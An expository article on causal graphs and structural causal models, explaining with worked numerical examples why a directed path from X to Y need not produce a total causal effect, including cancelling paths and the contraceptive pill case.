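# Why a directed path in a causal graph does not guarantee a causal effect

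## Structural equations, causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph is a diagram whose points are variables and whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Statisticians, epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use such graphs to work out what would happen if somebody changed part of a system, such as by giving patients a drug. Hitchcock's encyclopedia entry *Causal Models* (2018) traces the field to the statistical work of the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. In the version used most often for this subject, a set of equations determines both the arrows and the results of interventions.

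It is natural to read a chain of arrows from X to Y as a guarantee that changing X will change Y. It isn't one, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each milligram of a drug lowers blood pressure by two points directly. Each milligram also raises the level of some hormone by two units, and each unit of the hormone raises blood pressure by one point. Write X for the dose, M for the hormone and Y for blood pressure (both counted from a baseline), and let $N_M$ and $N_Y$ stand for everything else that bears on M and Y:

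$$M := 2X + N_M$$
$$Y := M - 2X + N_Y$$

The graph has an arrow from X to Y and a second directed path from X through M to Y. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels the two terms in X and leaves $Y = N_M + N_Y$. Blood pressure therefore has the same distribution whether a doctor sets the dose to 0, 5 or 50 milligrams.

To tell when a directed path can exist without a causal effect, we need exact definitions of the equations, the graph and the act of setting a variable. Throughout, X is the cause under study, Y the outcome, M a variable between them and N noise.

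### From equations to a graph

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, write the general form as

$$V_j := f_j(PA_j, N_j), \qquad j = 1, \dots, d.$$

Here $V_j$ is one of the d variables, $N_j$ is its noise term, and $PA_j$ is the set of its parents, meaning the other variables that appear in its equation. The sign := marks a one-way assignment from right to left. Y := X + N and X := Y − N are therefore different causal claims, even though they are algebraically equivalent: in the first, X causes Y, and in the second, Y causes X.

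The graph has one point per variable and an arrow into each variable from each of its parents. A variable that appears in an equation only in terms that never make a difference, such as 0·X, does not count as a parent. A directed path from X to Y is a sequence of arrows that all point the same way, beginning at X and ending at Y. If there is one, X is an ancestor of Y and Y is a descendant of X. Peters and colleagues assume that no directed path leads back to its starting point, so one can always compute the variables in order, beginning with those that have no parents.

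Probability enters the model through the noise terms. Drawing a value for every noise term and running the equations in order produces one individual. Repeating this many times produces a population with the distribution an observer would see if nobody intervened. Peters and colleagues also require the noise terms to be jointly independent, so that knowing some of them gives no information about the others. A hidden factor that affected both X and Y would make their noise terms dependent, so the modeller would have to add that factor to the model as a variable. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, treat independence as an extra assumption because one can write down structural equations without it.

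The graph shows which variables appear in each equation but not the form of the dependence. The drug's graph would be the same if the coefficient of X in the second equation were −3, but the dose would then have an effect.

### Setting a variable

The do-operator represents an intervention. Applying do(X:=x) replaces X's equation with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The distribution of Y in the altered model is the interventional distribution, written $P(Y \mid do(X:=x))$.

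Peters and colleagues have a three-variable example that works well here. With the letters changed, it is

$$W := N_W, \qquad X := W + N_X, \qquad Y := X + N_Y,$$

where all three noise terms are normal with mean 0, the first two with variance 1 and $N_Y$ with variance 0.1. The graph is the chain W → X → Y. Left to itself, the model gives X a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, and Y a mean of 0 and a variance of 2.1. Applying do(X:=3) takes three steps.

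1. Delete the equation X := W + $N_X$. The arrow from W to X goes with it.
2. Write X := 3 in its place.
3. Recompute. W's equation has not changed, so W still has mean 0 and variance 1. Y's equation has not changed either, but its input has: Y is now 3 + $N_Y$, with mean 3 and variance 0.1.

An intervention can change only variables downstream of the one it sets. If someone sets Y instead, this deletes the last equation and leaves X unchanged. Yet Y is an excellent predictor of X, and a better one than W, which is a cause of X. Knowing Y leaves a variance of about 0.095 in X, while knowing W leaves a variance of 1.

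The third step relies on an assumption about the world, usually called autonomy, that the other equations still hold after someone intervenes on X. Wang and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail. Giving a treatment may change a patient's behaviour or how the outcome is reported, and then Y's original equation no longer holds. Everything below assumes autonomy.

### Seeing and setting are different

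Observing that X has the value x means selecting the individuals for whom it happens to be x, whereas setting X to x makes it x for everyone. The difference is clearest when X and Y share a cause.

Peters and colleagues retell a case from ophthalmology. In 1999 Quinn and colleagues reported that children who slept with a night light were more often short-sighted. They cautioned that the study did not establish a causal link but suggested that missing a daily period of darkness might be a factor, and a patent application followed. In 2000 two groups found that the association was due to the parents. Short-sighted parents more often put a light in the child's room, and their children more often inherit short sight.

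For example, using invented numbers, suppose half of all children have short-sighted parents (Z = 1). These parents leave a light on (X = 1) with probability 0.8, and other parents do so with probability 0.2. Whatever the lighting, a child becomes short-sighted (Y = 1) with probability 0.5 if the parents are short-sighted and 0.1 if they are not. Among children who have a night light, 80% have short-sighted parents, so the share of short-sighted children is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. Among children without one, it is 0.18. This difference is due entirely to the parents' short-sightedness.

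Installing a light in every room deletes the equation by which parents choose the lighting, so the light no longer carries any information about the parents. Half the children still have short-sighted parents, and the share of children who are short-sighted is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. The share is also 0.30 if every light is removed.

### The truncated factorisation

There is a general formula behind this calculation. It starts from the Markov condition: given the values of its parents, each variable is independent of all the other variables that are not its descendants. Any structural causal model with an acyclic graph and independent noise terms satisfies it. The joint distribution of all the variables then splits into one factor per variable,

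$$p(v_1, \dots, v_d) = \prod_{j} p(v_j \mid pa_j),$$

where $pa_j$ stands for the values of the parents of $V_j$. An intervention on X replaces one equation, so it affects one factor. Strike out the factor for X, put x wherever X appears as a parent, and the result is the truncated factorisation:

$$p(v_1, \dots, v_d \mid do(X:=x)) = \prod_{V_j \neq X} p(v_j \mid pa_j)$$

for combinations of values in which X equals x, and zero for all others. The formula has several names because several people arrived at it. According to Wang and colleagues, Robins published it first, in 1986, as the g-computation algorithm formula; others later rediscovered it as the manipulation theorem and the truncation formula.

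If Z is a common cause of X and Y and the three make up the whole model, summing over Z gives

$$P(y \mid do(X:=x)) = \sum_z p(z)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Ordinary conditioning has $p(z \mid x)$ where this formula has $p(z)$. That is the only difference, but it can reverse a conclusion. Peters and colleagues work it out on real data about 700 patients with kidney stones, half of whom had open surgery and half a less invasive puncture procedure. Surgery succeeded in 78% of its cases and the puncture in 83%. But the surgeons had most of the large stones, which are harder to treat. Surgery did better on small stones (93% against 87%) and on large ones (73% against 69%). Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 large ones, so the formula gives

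$$0.93 \times \tfrac{357}{700} + 0.73 \times \tfrac{343}{700} \approx 0.832$$

for giving everyone surgery, and about 0.782 for giving everyone the puncture. The better treatment is the one with the lower raw success rate, provided that stone size is the only common cause. (The differences in this sample are not statistically significant; the example is about the arithmetic.)

### What counts as a total effect

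X has a total effect on Y if $P(Y \mid do(X:=x))$ differs for at least two values of x. In the chain W → X → Y above, X has a total effect on Y because the mean of Y differs between setting X to 3 and setting it to 4. The night light has no total effect on short sight, because the probability of short sight is 0.30 under both settings of the light.

The definition compares one intervention with another. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) likewise describes a causal effect as typically a contrast between the distributions under two different strategies for X. Some texts instead compare a single intervention with P(Y), the distribution of Y without intervention. This can give a different answer when X and Y share a cause.

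A randomised trial also compares two settings of X. *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) describes the procedure: experimenters split the subjects into two groups at random, give one group treatment $x_1$ and the other $x_0$, measure the outcomes, and test whether the two distributions differ. In the structural equations, the random assignment replaces whatever used to determine X. The graph of the trial therefore has no arrows into X, so nothing that influences the outcome can also have influenced who got which treatment. As a result, observing X in the trial gives the same distribution of Y as setting it. The outcomes in the group that received $x_1$ follow $P(Y \mid do(X:=x_1))$, and those in the other group follow $P(Y \mid do(X:=x_0))$. These two distributions differ exactly when X and Y are dependent in the trial.

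When applying the definition in practice, it matters that a trial compares only the settings it includes. Peters and colleagues imagine a treatment that can be no pill, a placebo, or the real drug. If the trial randomises over all three, recovery may well depend on treatment merely because swallowing any pill helps. If it randomises over only the placebo and the drug, any remaining dependence must come from the drug's chemistry.

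The definition of a total effect also concerns the whole distribution of Y, while many trials report only the average causal effect, which is the difference between the two means. A treatment that doubled the spread of blood pressure without changing its mean would have a total effect but an average effect of zero. When there is a directed path but no total effect, the entire distribution of Y stays the same, not only its mean.

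### An effect needs a directed path

If no directed path leads from X to Y, then X is guaranteed to have no total effect on Y. The proof also requires the concept of a blocked path.

A path not described as "directed" may follow arrows in either direction. A variable on a path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows on the path point into it, as V does in → V ←. Let S be a set of variables whose values we hold fixed. S blocks a path if the path passes through a member of S that is not a collider, or if it contains a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in S. Under the graphical form of the Markov condition, X and Y are independent given S if S blocks every path between them. For the proof, S can be empty, and an empty set blocks exactly those paths that contain a collider. The intuition is that two independent causes of a common effect carry no information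 about each other when the effect is unobserved.

Suppose there is no directed path from X to Y, and a fair coin toss sets X to one of any two values x and x′, as in a randomised trial. Randomising X deletes every arrow into it, so every remaining path from X to Y starts with an arrow out of X. Deleting arrows can't create a directed path, so each of these paths must also contain an arrow pointing back towards X. The first such arrow meets the arrow before it head to head, forming a collider, which blocks the path. Since every path is blocked, X and Y are independent in the randomised model. The distribution of Y is therefore the same whether X is set to x or x′, so $P(Y \mid do(X:=x))$ equals $P(Y \mid do(X:=x'))$. Because x and x′ were arbitrary, X has no total effect on Y.

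We can also reach this conclusion by substitution, which Peters and colleagues use to show that a model determines a unique distribution. After applying do(X:=x), we replace each variable on the right-hand side of Y's equation with its own equation, and repeat until only noise terms and possibly the constant x remain. The constant can enter only through a series of substitutions from Y back to X, and every such series traces a directed path from X to Y, so without a path the formula does not contain x.

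This version also rules out a unit-level effect, because if x is not in the formula, changing X does not change any individual's Y. The argument does not require the noise terms to be independent, so it still holds when there is a hidden common cause.

### A directed path does not guarantee an effect

If there is a directed path from X to Y, the same substitution can bring x into the formula for Y. The functions and the noise determine whether the distribution of Y then depends on x, and the graph does not specify either. Peters and colleagues show in one proposition that a directed path is necessary for a total effect but does not guarantee one. They prove the second part with a linear model in which the effects along two paths cancel.

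In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) restate the warning that a directed path does not guarantee a causal effect, then use it as a design goal. They train a neural network to produce a summary of the data on which some unwanted variable, such as a person's sex, has no total effect. There is still a directed path from the variable to the summary, because the variable influences the data and the network computes the summary from the data.

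A directed path can fail to produce a total effect in these ways:

- Two or more paths from X to Y can carry influences that add up to exactly zero, as in the drug example.
- X can change M, and M can change Y, while the particular changes that X makes in M are ones to which Y does not respond.
- X can raise Y for some individuals and lower it for others in just the proportions that leave the distribution across the population where it was.
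- A backup can make up for a change in X, so that the effect is dormant and shows only when someone sets another variable too, as in an example from *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) where setting one variable has no effect by itself but, once a second variable is set, lowers the probability of an outcome from 1/4 to 1/8.

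## What an arrow in a causal graph asserts

Some of these failures can happen with a single arrow, so it matters what an arrow from X to Y means. Authors use it in at least five ways. It may mean only that X appears in Y's equation. It may mean that the value of the equation varies with X, that X still helps to predict Y for someone who already knows Y's other parents, or that an intervention on X can change Y while further interventions hold everything else fixed. It may also mean only that the person who drew the arrow was unwilling to rule out an effect. Even with very simple equations, an arrow can be correct in one of these senses but not in another.

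### Occurring in the equation and making a difference

X does not count as a parent of Y in Y := 0·X + N. If it did, this model and Y := N would have different graphs but make all the same predictions. Peters and colleagues use the term "structural minimality" for the rule that a function should leave out any input that never affects its output. They prove that each model has exactly one version with the fewest inputs. Switching to that version does not change the observed distribution, any interventional distribution, or any conclusion about what would have happened to a particular individual. Structural minimality is therefore a convention for writing models down, not an assumption about the world that could be false.

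Under this convention, an arrow from X to Y means that the function for Y gives different results for two values of X, given some fixed values of Y's other parents and the noise. This is the functional reading of an arrow. It concerns possible individuals and does not guarantee that changing X changes the distribution of Y in the population. For example, if Y is the exclusive-or of X and a fair coin toss, switching X flips every individual's Y, but Y still equals 1 with probability one half.

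### Causal minimality

Structural minimality is a condition on functions, which nobody observes directly, whereas causal minimality is a condition on the distribution of the data. A distribution satisfies causal minimality with respect to a graph if the Markov condition holds for that graph but would fail if any arrow were removed.

An equivalent condition, which is easier to apply, is that each variable must depend on each of its parents, given the values of its remaining parents. Gebharter and Schurz, in *How Occam's Razor Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation*, call this productivity and prove the equivalence for finite acyclic models. Their proof uses the factorisation of the joint distribution into one factor per variable. If r denotes the values of Y's parents other than X, then Y's factor is $p(y \mid x, r)$.

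- Suppose Y is independent of X given the other parents. Then $p(y \mid x, r)$ equals $p(y \mid r)$, and the joint distribution also factorises along the graph without the arrow from X to Y. One can remove the arrow, so causal minimality fails.
- Suppose instead that one can remove the arrow and keep the Markov condition. In the smaller graph X is neither a parent nor a descendant of Y, so the Markov condition makes Y independent of X given Y's remaining parents.

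The drug example from the previous section satisfies causal minimality. Among patients with the same hormone level, those on a higher dose tend to have lower blood pressure, so deleting the arrow from dose to blood pressure would contradict the data. But the example violates faithfulness, a stronger condition that requires the graph to imply every independence in the distribution. Dose and blood pressure are independent only because the two paths cancel, and the graph doesn't imply that independence.

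The exclusive-or model satisfies structural minimality but violates causal minimality. X is Y's only parent and the two are independent, so the graph fits the data equally well without the arrow from X to Y.

### Interventions outside the observed range

An arrow can also fail the test of causal minimality because the data cover too few values of X. Suppose that X varies uniformly between 0 and 1 when nobody intervenes, and that

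$$Y := \max(0, X - 1) + N.$$

A relief valve that opens at a pressure of 1 would behave like this in a plant whose pressure normally stays below 1. In the observed range the first term is always zero, so Y equals N and is independent of X. Causal minimality therefore fails, and no amount of observational data could show that the arrow belongs in the graph. Yet do(X:=0.5) gives Y = N and do(X:=3) gives Y = 2 + N, so raising the pressure to 3 shifts the whole distribution of Y up by 2.

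Peters and colleagues point out that data cannot distinguish a function of X from a constant if the two differ only at values that X never takes. The truncated factorisation does not help here, because it requires $p(y \mid x)$ at x = 3, and a conditional probability given something that never happens is undefined. So when they define a causal model by a graph and probabilities, without structural equations, they make the conditional distributions part of the model. Someone has to supply the distribution of Y given X = 3 from knowledge of valves.

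The problem disappears if X ranges widely enough. If X had a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, it would exceed 1 about 16% of the time, and Y would tend to be higher when it did. Peters and colleagues prove a general result for models with additive noise, in which each variable is a function of its parents plus a noise term. If the functions are differentiable and every noise term has positive density everywhere, causal minimality holds as long as each function varies with each parent. (The valve function is not differentiable at X = 1, but squaring its first term would make it so.) In a linear model with normal noise, for instance, the data support every arrow with a non-zero coefficient.

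If the joint density is continuous and positive everywhere, deleting an arrow that violates causal minimality also doesn't change the distribution under any intervention. The models with and without the arrow may still imply different counterfactuals for individuals.

### Woodward's direct cause

The valve example is a reason to define an arrow by what interventions would do, whether or not anybody performs them. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* examines the best-known definition of this kind, which the philosopher James Woodward gave in 2003. Under Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while other interventions held all the remaining variables in the set fixed at some values.

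The valve's pressure qualifies because one could set it to 3. X does not qualify in Y := 0·X + N. It also does not qualify in the exclusive-or model if the set contains only X and Y.

X can be a direct cause of Y even if it makes a difference to Y only at some values of the other variables. In Eberhardt's example, the fuel level is a direct cause of whether a car's engine starts because a full petrol tank makes a difference when the battery is charged, even though it makes none when the battery is dead. Whether X is a direct cause also depends on which variables are in the set. If X affects Y only through M, X is a direct cause of Y relative to the set {X, Y} but not relative to {X, M, Y}.

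The meaning of "possible" is more disputed. Woodward does not want to require that anyone could carry out the intervention, because the Moon's gravity causes the tides and nobody can adjust it. But *Interventionism*, a critique of Woodward's account, argues that logical possibility is too weak a requirement. In some logically possible world, interventions on the use of birth control pills regularly lead to changes in epilepsy, so the pills would count as a direct cause of epilepsy. One could allow only interventions that the true causal model allows, but this would be circular, according to the critique, because the definition was supposed to explain what causation is. The circularity is a serious objection to an analysis of causation, but it does not matter to someone who already has the structural equations and wants to know which arrows to draw, because the equations determine what would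 happen under each intervention.

For models without hidden common causes, Gebharter and Schurz prove that, under certain conditions, there is an arrow from X to Y exactly when X is a direct cause of Y in Woodward's sense. They add devices to the model that can set every variable other than Y, and assume that the enlarged model satisfies the Markov condition and causal minimality. The devices must be able to produce every value of X, because Y might respond only to values they would otherwise miss. They must also be able to produce every combination of values of the other variables, because X might make a difference to Y only under some combinations (as with the dead battery).

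An engineer who could set the valve's pressure only between 0 and 1 would find no effect, but sometimes setting it to 3 would generate new data in which X and Y are dependent. Causal minimality can therefore hold in the enlarged model even though it fails in the original one.

### When causal minimality follows from Woodward's definition

Zhang and Spirtes (2011) argue in *Intervention, determinism, and the causal minimality condition* that causal minimality follows from the interventionist account of causation, given the Markov condition and a positive probability for every combination of values. They consider this a better justification for minimality than a preference for simple graphs.

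Suppose a graph has an arrow from X to Y exactly when X is a direct cause of Y in Woodward's sense, but causal minimality fails. Then for some arrow from X to Y, Y is independent of X given Y's other parents. Because every combination of values occurs, $p(y \mid x, r)$ is defined for every value x of X and all values r of the other parents, and it is the same for all x. By the truncated factorisation, this is also the distribution of Y when X is set to x and the other parents are held at r. No intervention on X would then change Y with the other variables fixed, so X is not a direct cause of Y and the graph should not have that arrow.

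The argument breaks down when one variable determines another. For example, let X be a fair coin toss with values 0 and 1, and let

$$M := X, \qquad Y := X + M + N.$$

Knowing M reveals X, so X adds nothing further to the prediction of Y. A model without the arrow from X to Y, in which Y := 2M + N, fits the observational data perfectly, so causal minimality fails. X is still a direct cause of Y, because changing X from 0 to 1 while holding M at 1 raises Y by 1.

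Zhang and Spirtes argue that an interventionist still has a pragmatic reason to assume causal minimality in deterministic cases. They recommend judging such assumptions partly by how people will later use the graph for counterfactual reasoning. In the coin example, deleting the arrow makes no difference to someone who only ever sets X, because both versions give Y = 2x + N. But under do(M:=1), the model without the arrow predicts Y = 2 + N for everyone, while the correct answer for half the population is 1 + N.

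### An arrow that only a soft intervention reveals

Eberhardt constructs a harder case for Woodward's definition. A scientist observes three variables, relabeled here as X, M and Y, each of which is 0 or 1. X has arrows to M and Y, and M has an arrow to Y. A hidden variable U influences X and Y, and another hidden variable W influences M and Y.

The arrow from X to Y makes a difference only when U, X and M all equal 1. Y then equals 1 with probability 0.65 if W = 1, and with probability 0.9 if W = 0. Without the arrow, both probabilities would be 0.8. But W equals 1 in 40% of cases, and

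$$0.4 \times 0.65 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.8.$$

A scientist who sets X and M to 1 and cannot see W therefore gets the same results as if there were no arrow. Passive observation doesn't reveal the arrow either. When X = 1, M equals 1 with probability 0.8 whatever the value of W, so seeing M = 1 gives no information about W and the average stays at 0.8. According to Eberhardt, the models with and without the arrow give the same probabilities for everything the scientist could observe passively and for the results of every surgical intervention on X, M and Y. A surgical intervention replaces a variable's normal causes, as the do-operator does.

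So X is not a direct cause of Y relative to {X, M, Y}, but it is relative to the larger set that includes U and W. This is because, with U, W and M all set to 1, changing X from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that Y = 1 from 0.8 to 0.65.

Changing the variable set can alter the verdict in other cases too, and Woodward's definition allows for that. The difficulty comes from soft interventions, which change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting it off from them. Adding $5,000 to everyone's income is a soft intervention, whereas fixing everyone's income at a given figure is surgical.

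Suppose the scientist raises the probability that M = 1 when X and W are both 1 from 0.8 to 0.85. M now carries information about W. Among cases with X = M = 1, the probability that Y = 1 falls from 0.8 to about 0.798, which it would not do without the arrow. A stronger intervention has a larger effect: lowering the same probability for M from 0.8 to 0.2 would raise the probability that Y = 1 to about 0.841. So the scientist can detect the arrow without observing U or W, even though Woodward's definition implies that the arrow does not exist relative to the observed variables.

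Eberhardt considers several repairs to Woodward's definition and finds a problem with each. Woodward could require faithfulness, but deterministic relationships violate it, and the definition ought to cover them. Allowing soft interventions would add the missing arrow, but many soft interventions are hard to carry out, or even describe, without already knowing what else influences the variable. Randomised trials have the great advantage of not requiring that knowledge. If the definition is left unchanged, an experiment can demonstrate a direct effect that does not count as one under the definition.

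The example needs an exact relation between the probabilities, and Eberhardt shows that such relations have probability zero if one draws the probabilities at random from a continuous distribution. In a finite sample, though, an approximate relation is enough to hide the arrow. A structural causal model with independent noise terms must also include U and W as variables, because each influences two others. Relative to that full set, Woodward's definition gives the right answer. The difficulty arises when scientists leave common causes out of their models, as they often have to.

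### Arrows that leave an effect open

These readings of an arrow suit someone who knows the equations or could discover them by experiment. In practice, people often draw the graph first, from partial knowledge, and add an arrow wherever they cannot rule out an effect.

An arrow in a postulated causal graph is compatible with an effect of zero. Pearl (2018), in *Can DAGs Do the Un-doable?* (DAGs are directed acyclic graphs), discusses an example from a correspondent, Igor Mandel. Mandel imagined a researcher who wants to know what gives food its calories but has never heard of fat or protein. The researcher draws arrows to calories from carbohydrate, water and fibre. In his example, water and fibre correlate with calories but contribute none. Mandel asked whether causal graphs could separate the variables with zero effect from the rest. Pearl replied that no method can do this from data alone,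 without causal assumptions. Given a postulated model, graphical methods can determine which arrows should have a zero coefficient, which should have a non-zero one, and which will remain undecided.

If an arrow only allows for an effect, the graph's assumptions must lie in its missing arrows. Peters and colleagues show that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can fit any distribution. Each arrow left out of such a graph adds a claim that could be false.

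The invented night-light numbers from the previous section show how omitting an arrow can bias an estimate even when adding a wrong one does not. Suppose a researcher wrongly suspects that night lights affect eyesight and adds an arrow from the light to the child's short sight. The adjustment formula still correctly gives a 0.30 probability of short sight with or without the light, because among children whose parents have the same eyesight, short sight does not depend on the light in the data. Now suppose the researcher also omits the arrow from the parents' short sight to the child's. The light is then the only direct cause of the child's short sight in the graph, and the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning. It gives 0.42 with the light and 0.18 without it, a false effect of 24 percentage points.

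The permissive reading is compatible with structural minimality because the two apply at different stages. A researcher should draw the arrow while the coefficient of X is unknown and delete it after learning that the coefficient is zero.

However, missing arrows do not give the remaining arrows their causal meaning. With only two variables, neither X → Y nor Y → X implies any independences, so both graphs fit any data. Choosing between them requires a causal assumption that the probabilities do not contain. In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) argues for a clean separation between formal causal language and intuitive causal assumptions. He also argues that drawing causal conclusions from independences in observational data needs more explicit justification than it usually gets.

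### Treating an arrow as an effect

Recent work still infers effects from arrows too quickly. In *Enhancing Causal Effect Estimation with Diffusion-Generated Data*, Chen, Shen and Pan (2025) use a generative model to simulate what would have happened under a different treatment. They assume what they call causal minimality to ensure that each parent has a "non-vanishing" effect. But the condition they state, that each function varies with each parent for some values of its other inputs, is structural minimality, which does not guarantee an effect on the population.

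Chen and colleagues themselves give an example in which an arrow comes with a direct effect of zero:

$$Y := X \cdot N,$$

where N is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. X is a parent of Y, but the mean of Y is 0 for every setting of X, and they define effects as differences between means. The spread of Y does depend on X. Under do(X:=1), Y lies more than 2 away from zero about 5% of the time, and under do(X:=3) about half the time. X therefore has a total effect on Y.

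Whether an arrow from X to Y means that X affects Y therefore depends on how the arrow is read and on the kind of effect. On the functional reading, the arrow guarantees that changing X would change Y for some possible individual when Y's other parents have suitable values. On Woodward's definition, it guarantees that changing X would change the distribution of Y when the other variables are held fixed at suitable values.

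None of these readings of an arrow guarantees a total effect. In the drug example, the arrow from dose to blood pressure passes every test in this section, but the dose has no total effect on blood pressure.

The table applies the readings to four equations for Y. "Yes" means that X → Y belongs in the graph on that reading. For models with independent noise terms, the conditions in the first four rows get stricter from top to bottom.

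| What X → Y means | 0·X + N | Exclusive-or of X and a fair coin | max(0, X − 1) + N, with X observed only between 0 and 1 | M − 2X + N (the drug example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X occurs in Y's equation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The function varies with X for some noise value (structural minimality) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some intervention on X changes the distribution of Y with the other variables held fixed (Woodward's direct cause) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
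| Y depends on X in the data, given Y's other parents (causal minimality) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nobody has ruled out an effect (permissive reading) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

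## Two paths that cancel

In the drug example, the dose has no total effect on blood pressure because its two paths carry equal and opposite changes. Replacing the numbers with letters shows exactly when this happens. Let

$$M := aX + N_M$$
$$Y := bM + cX + N_Y$$

Here a is the change in M for each unit of X, b is the change in Y for each unit of M when X stays fixed, and c is the change in Y for each unit of X when M stays fixed. Substituting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives

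$$Y = b(aX + N_M) + cX + N_Y = (ab + c)X + bN_M + N_Y.$$

Under do(X:=x), raising x by one unit therefore changes Y by ab + c, where ab comes from the path through M and c from the arrow X → Y. If ab + c = 0, X drops out of the formula and has no total effect on Y. In the drug example, a = 2, b = 1 and c = −2.

In larger linear models too, each directed path from X to Y contributes the product of its coefficients, and the total effect is the sum of these products. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, derives this rule from a method that Sewall Wright published in 1921. Three paths with products 4, −1 and −3 therefore give a total effect of zero, even though no two of them cancel each other.

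### Cancellation for every individual

Now set a = 2, b = 3 and c = −6, so that ab + c = 0 and

$$Y = 3N_M + N_Y$$

whatever value someone gives X. The right-hand side contains only the individual's own noise terms, so X has no unit-level effect either. For example, take an individual with $N_M = 1$ and $N_Y = -2$:

| Intervention | M | Y = 3M − 6X + $N_Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| do(X:=0) | 1 | 3 − 0 − 2 = 1 |
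| do(X:=5) | 11 | 33 − 30 − 2 = 1 |
| do(X:=6) | 13 | 39 − 36 − 2 = 1 |
| do(X:=5, M:=11) | 11 | 33 − 30 − 2 = 1 |
| do(X:=6, M:=11) | 11 | 33 − 36 − 2 = −5 |

The last two rows show that X affects Y when we also intervene to fix M. Under do(X:=x, M:=m), Y equals 3m − 6x + $N_Y$, so each extra unit of X lowers Y by 6, whatever the value of m. X therefore has a dormant effect on Y.

Changing any one of the three coefficients would also end the cancellation and bring the effect back, without fixing M at a constant. For example, if something halved the response of M to X, so that a = 1, the total effect would be 3 − 6 = −3.

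In a linear model, every individual responds to a given change in X by the same amount, a property Pearl calls "effect homogeneity." A zero average effect therefore implies a zero effect on each individual. Effect homogeneity is a special feature of linear models, and the contraceptive pill example below lacks it.

### A different graph with the same data

Peters and colleagues point out that when the two paths cancel in a linear model with normal noise, the graph X → M ← Y can produce the same distribution. Someone who observes only X, M and Y might therefore draw this graph instead, in which M is a collider and X has no directed path to Y.

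To see this with numbers, let X, $N_M$ and $N_Y$ be independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Call the model with a = 2, b = 3 and c = −6 the cancelling model. The collider model is

$$Y := N'_Y, \qquad M := 2X + 0.3Y + N'_M,$$

where X is as before, $N'_Y$ has variance 10 and $N'_M$ has variance 0.1. In both models X has variance 1, M has variance 5 and Y has variance 10. The covariance is 2 between X and M, 3 between M and Y, and 0 between X and Y. For jointly normal variables with mean 0, these figures determine the whole distribution, so no amount of passive observation could tell the models apart.

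Experiments that set only X would not help. X has no parents in either model, so setting it to x gives the same distribution of M and Y as observing that it equals x. But setting M does distinguish the models. Under do(M:=1), the cancelling model gives Y = 3 − 6X + $N_Y$, which has mean 3 and variance 37. In the collider model M is an effect of Y, so setting M leaves Y with mean 0 and variance 10. (Setting Y would work too, since it changes M only in the collider model.)

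Statistical adjustment for M doesn't show which model is true either. In both models, the best prediction of Y from X and M is 3M − 6X. The −6 is the effect of X on Y with M held fixed if the cancelling model is true, but an artefact of comparing cases with the same M if the collider model is true. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* gives the example of a bathtub in which inflow rate and drain size are independent and both affect the depth of the water. Among baths with the same depth, a faster inflow tends to go with a larger drain, but turning up the tap does not enlarge the drain.

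A researcher who assumes faithfulness will choose the collider graph, because it implies that X and Y are independent and the cancelling graph does not. Causal minimality does not favour either graph, because the distribution satisfies it with respect to both. If the cancelling model is true, the researcher will correctly conclude that setting X has no effect on Y, but will wrongly conclude the same about setting M. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely.

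### The contraceptive pill

The best-known example of opposing paths comes from a 1976 note by Germund Hesslow. The contraceptive pill can cause blood clots (thrombosis) through its effects on the blood. It also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock 2003) explains that Hesslow used the example to argue against theories that require a cause to raise the probability of its effect.

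Let X be 1 for women who take the pill and 0 for those who don't, let M be 1 for women who become pregnant, and let Y be 1 for women who develop thrombosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's risk of thrombosis per thousand is

$$1 + 0.8X + 5M,$$

and that the probability of pregnancy is 0.20 without the pill and 0.04 with it. The average risks are then

$$\text{without the pill: } 1 + 5 \times 0.20 = 2$$
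$$\text{with the pill: } 1 + 0.8 + 5 \times 0.04 = 2.$$

Because Y has only two values, equal risks with and without the pill mean equal distributions of Y, so the pill has no total effect on thrombosis. Yet it raises the risk from 1 to 1.8 per thousand among women who are not pregnant, and from 6 to 6.8 per thousand among women who are.

Unlike X in the linear model, the pill changes the risk for individual women. Suppose it never causes a pregnancy. Then out of every 100 women, 4 become pregnant with or without it, 80 do not become pregnant either way, and 16 become pregnant only if they don't take it. The pill adds 0.8 per thousand to the risk of the 84 women whose pregnancy status it does not change. For the other 16, it adds 0.8 and removes 5, a net reduction of 4.2. The average effect is zero because 84 × 0.8 equals 16 × 4.2.

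The exact balance is a stipulation. It is well established that pills containing oestrogen raise the risk of clots in the veins, as do pregnancy and the weeks after birth, but nothing makes these risks offset each other exactly. Hitchcock states that the pill lowers the overall risk among fertile, sexually active non-smokers under 35 who are otherwise at low risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* states that for many women the protective path is stronger. Both are philosophical discussions that give no measured risks, so they are weak evidence about the size of the net effect.

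Whatever the true figures, the net effect must depend on how likely a woman is to become pregnant. If her probability of pregnancy without the pill is p, and the pill cuts it by four fifths as in the invented numbers, her risk changes by 0.8 − 4p per thousand. The change is zero only at p = 0.2. The pill raises the risk by 0.6 per thousand at p = 0.05 and lowers it by 1.2 per thousand at p = 0.5.

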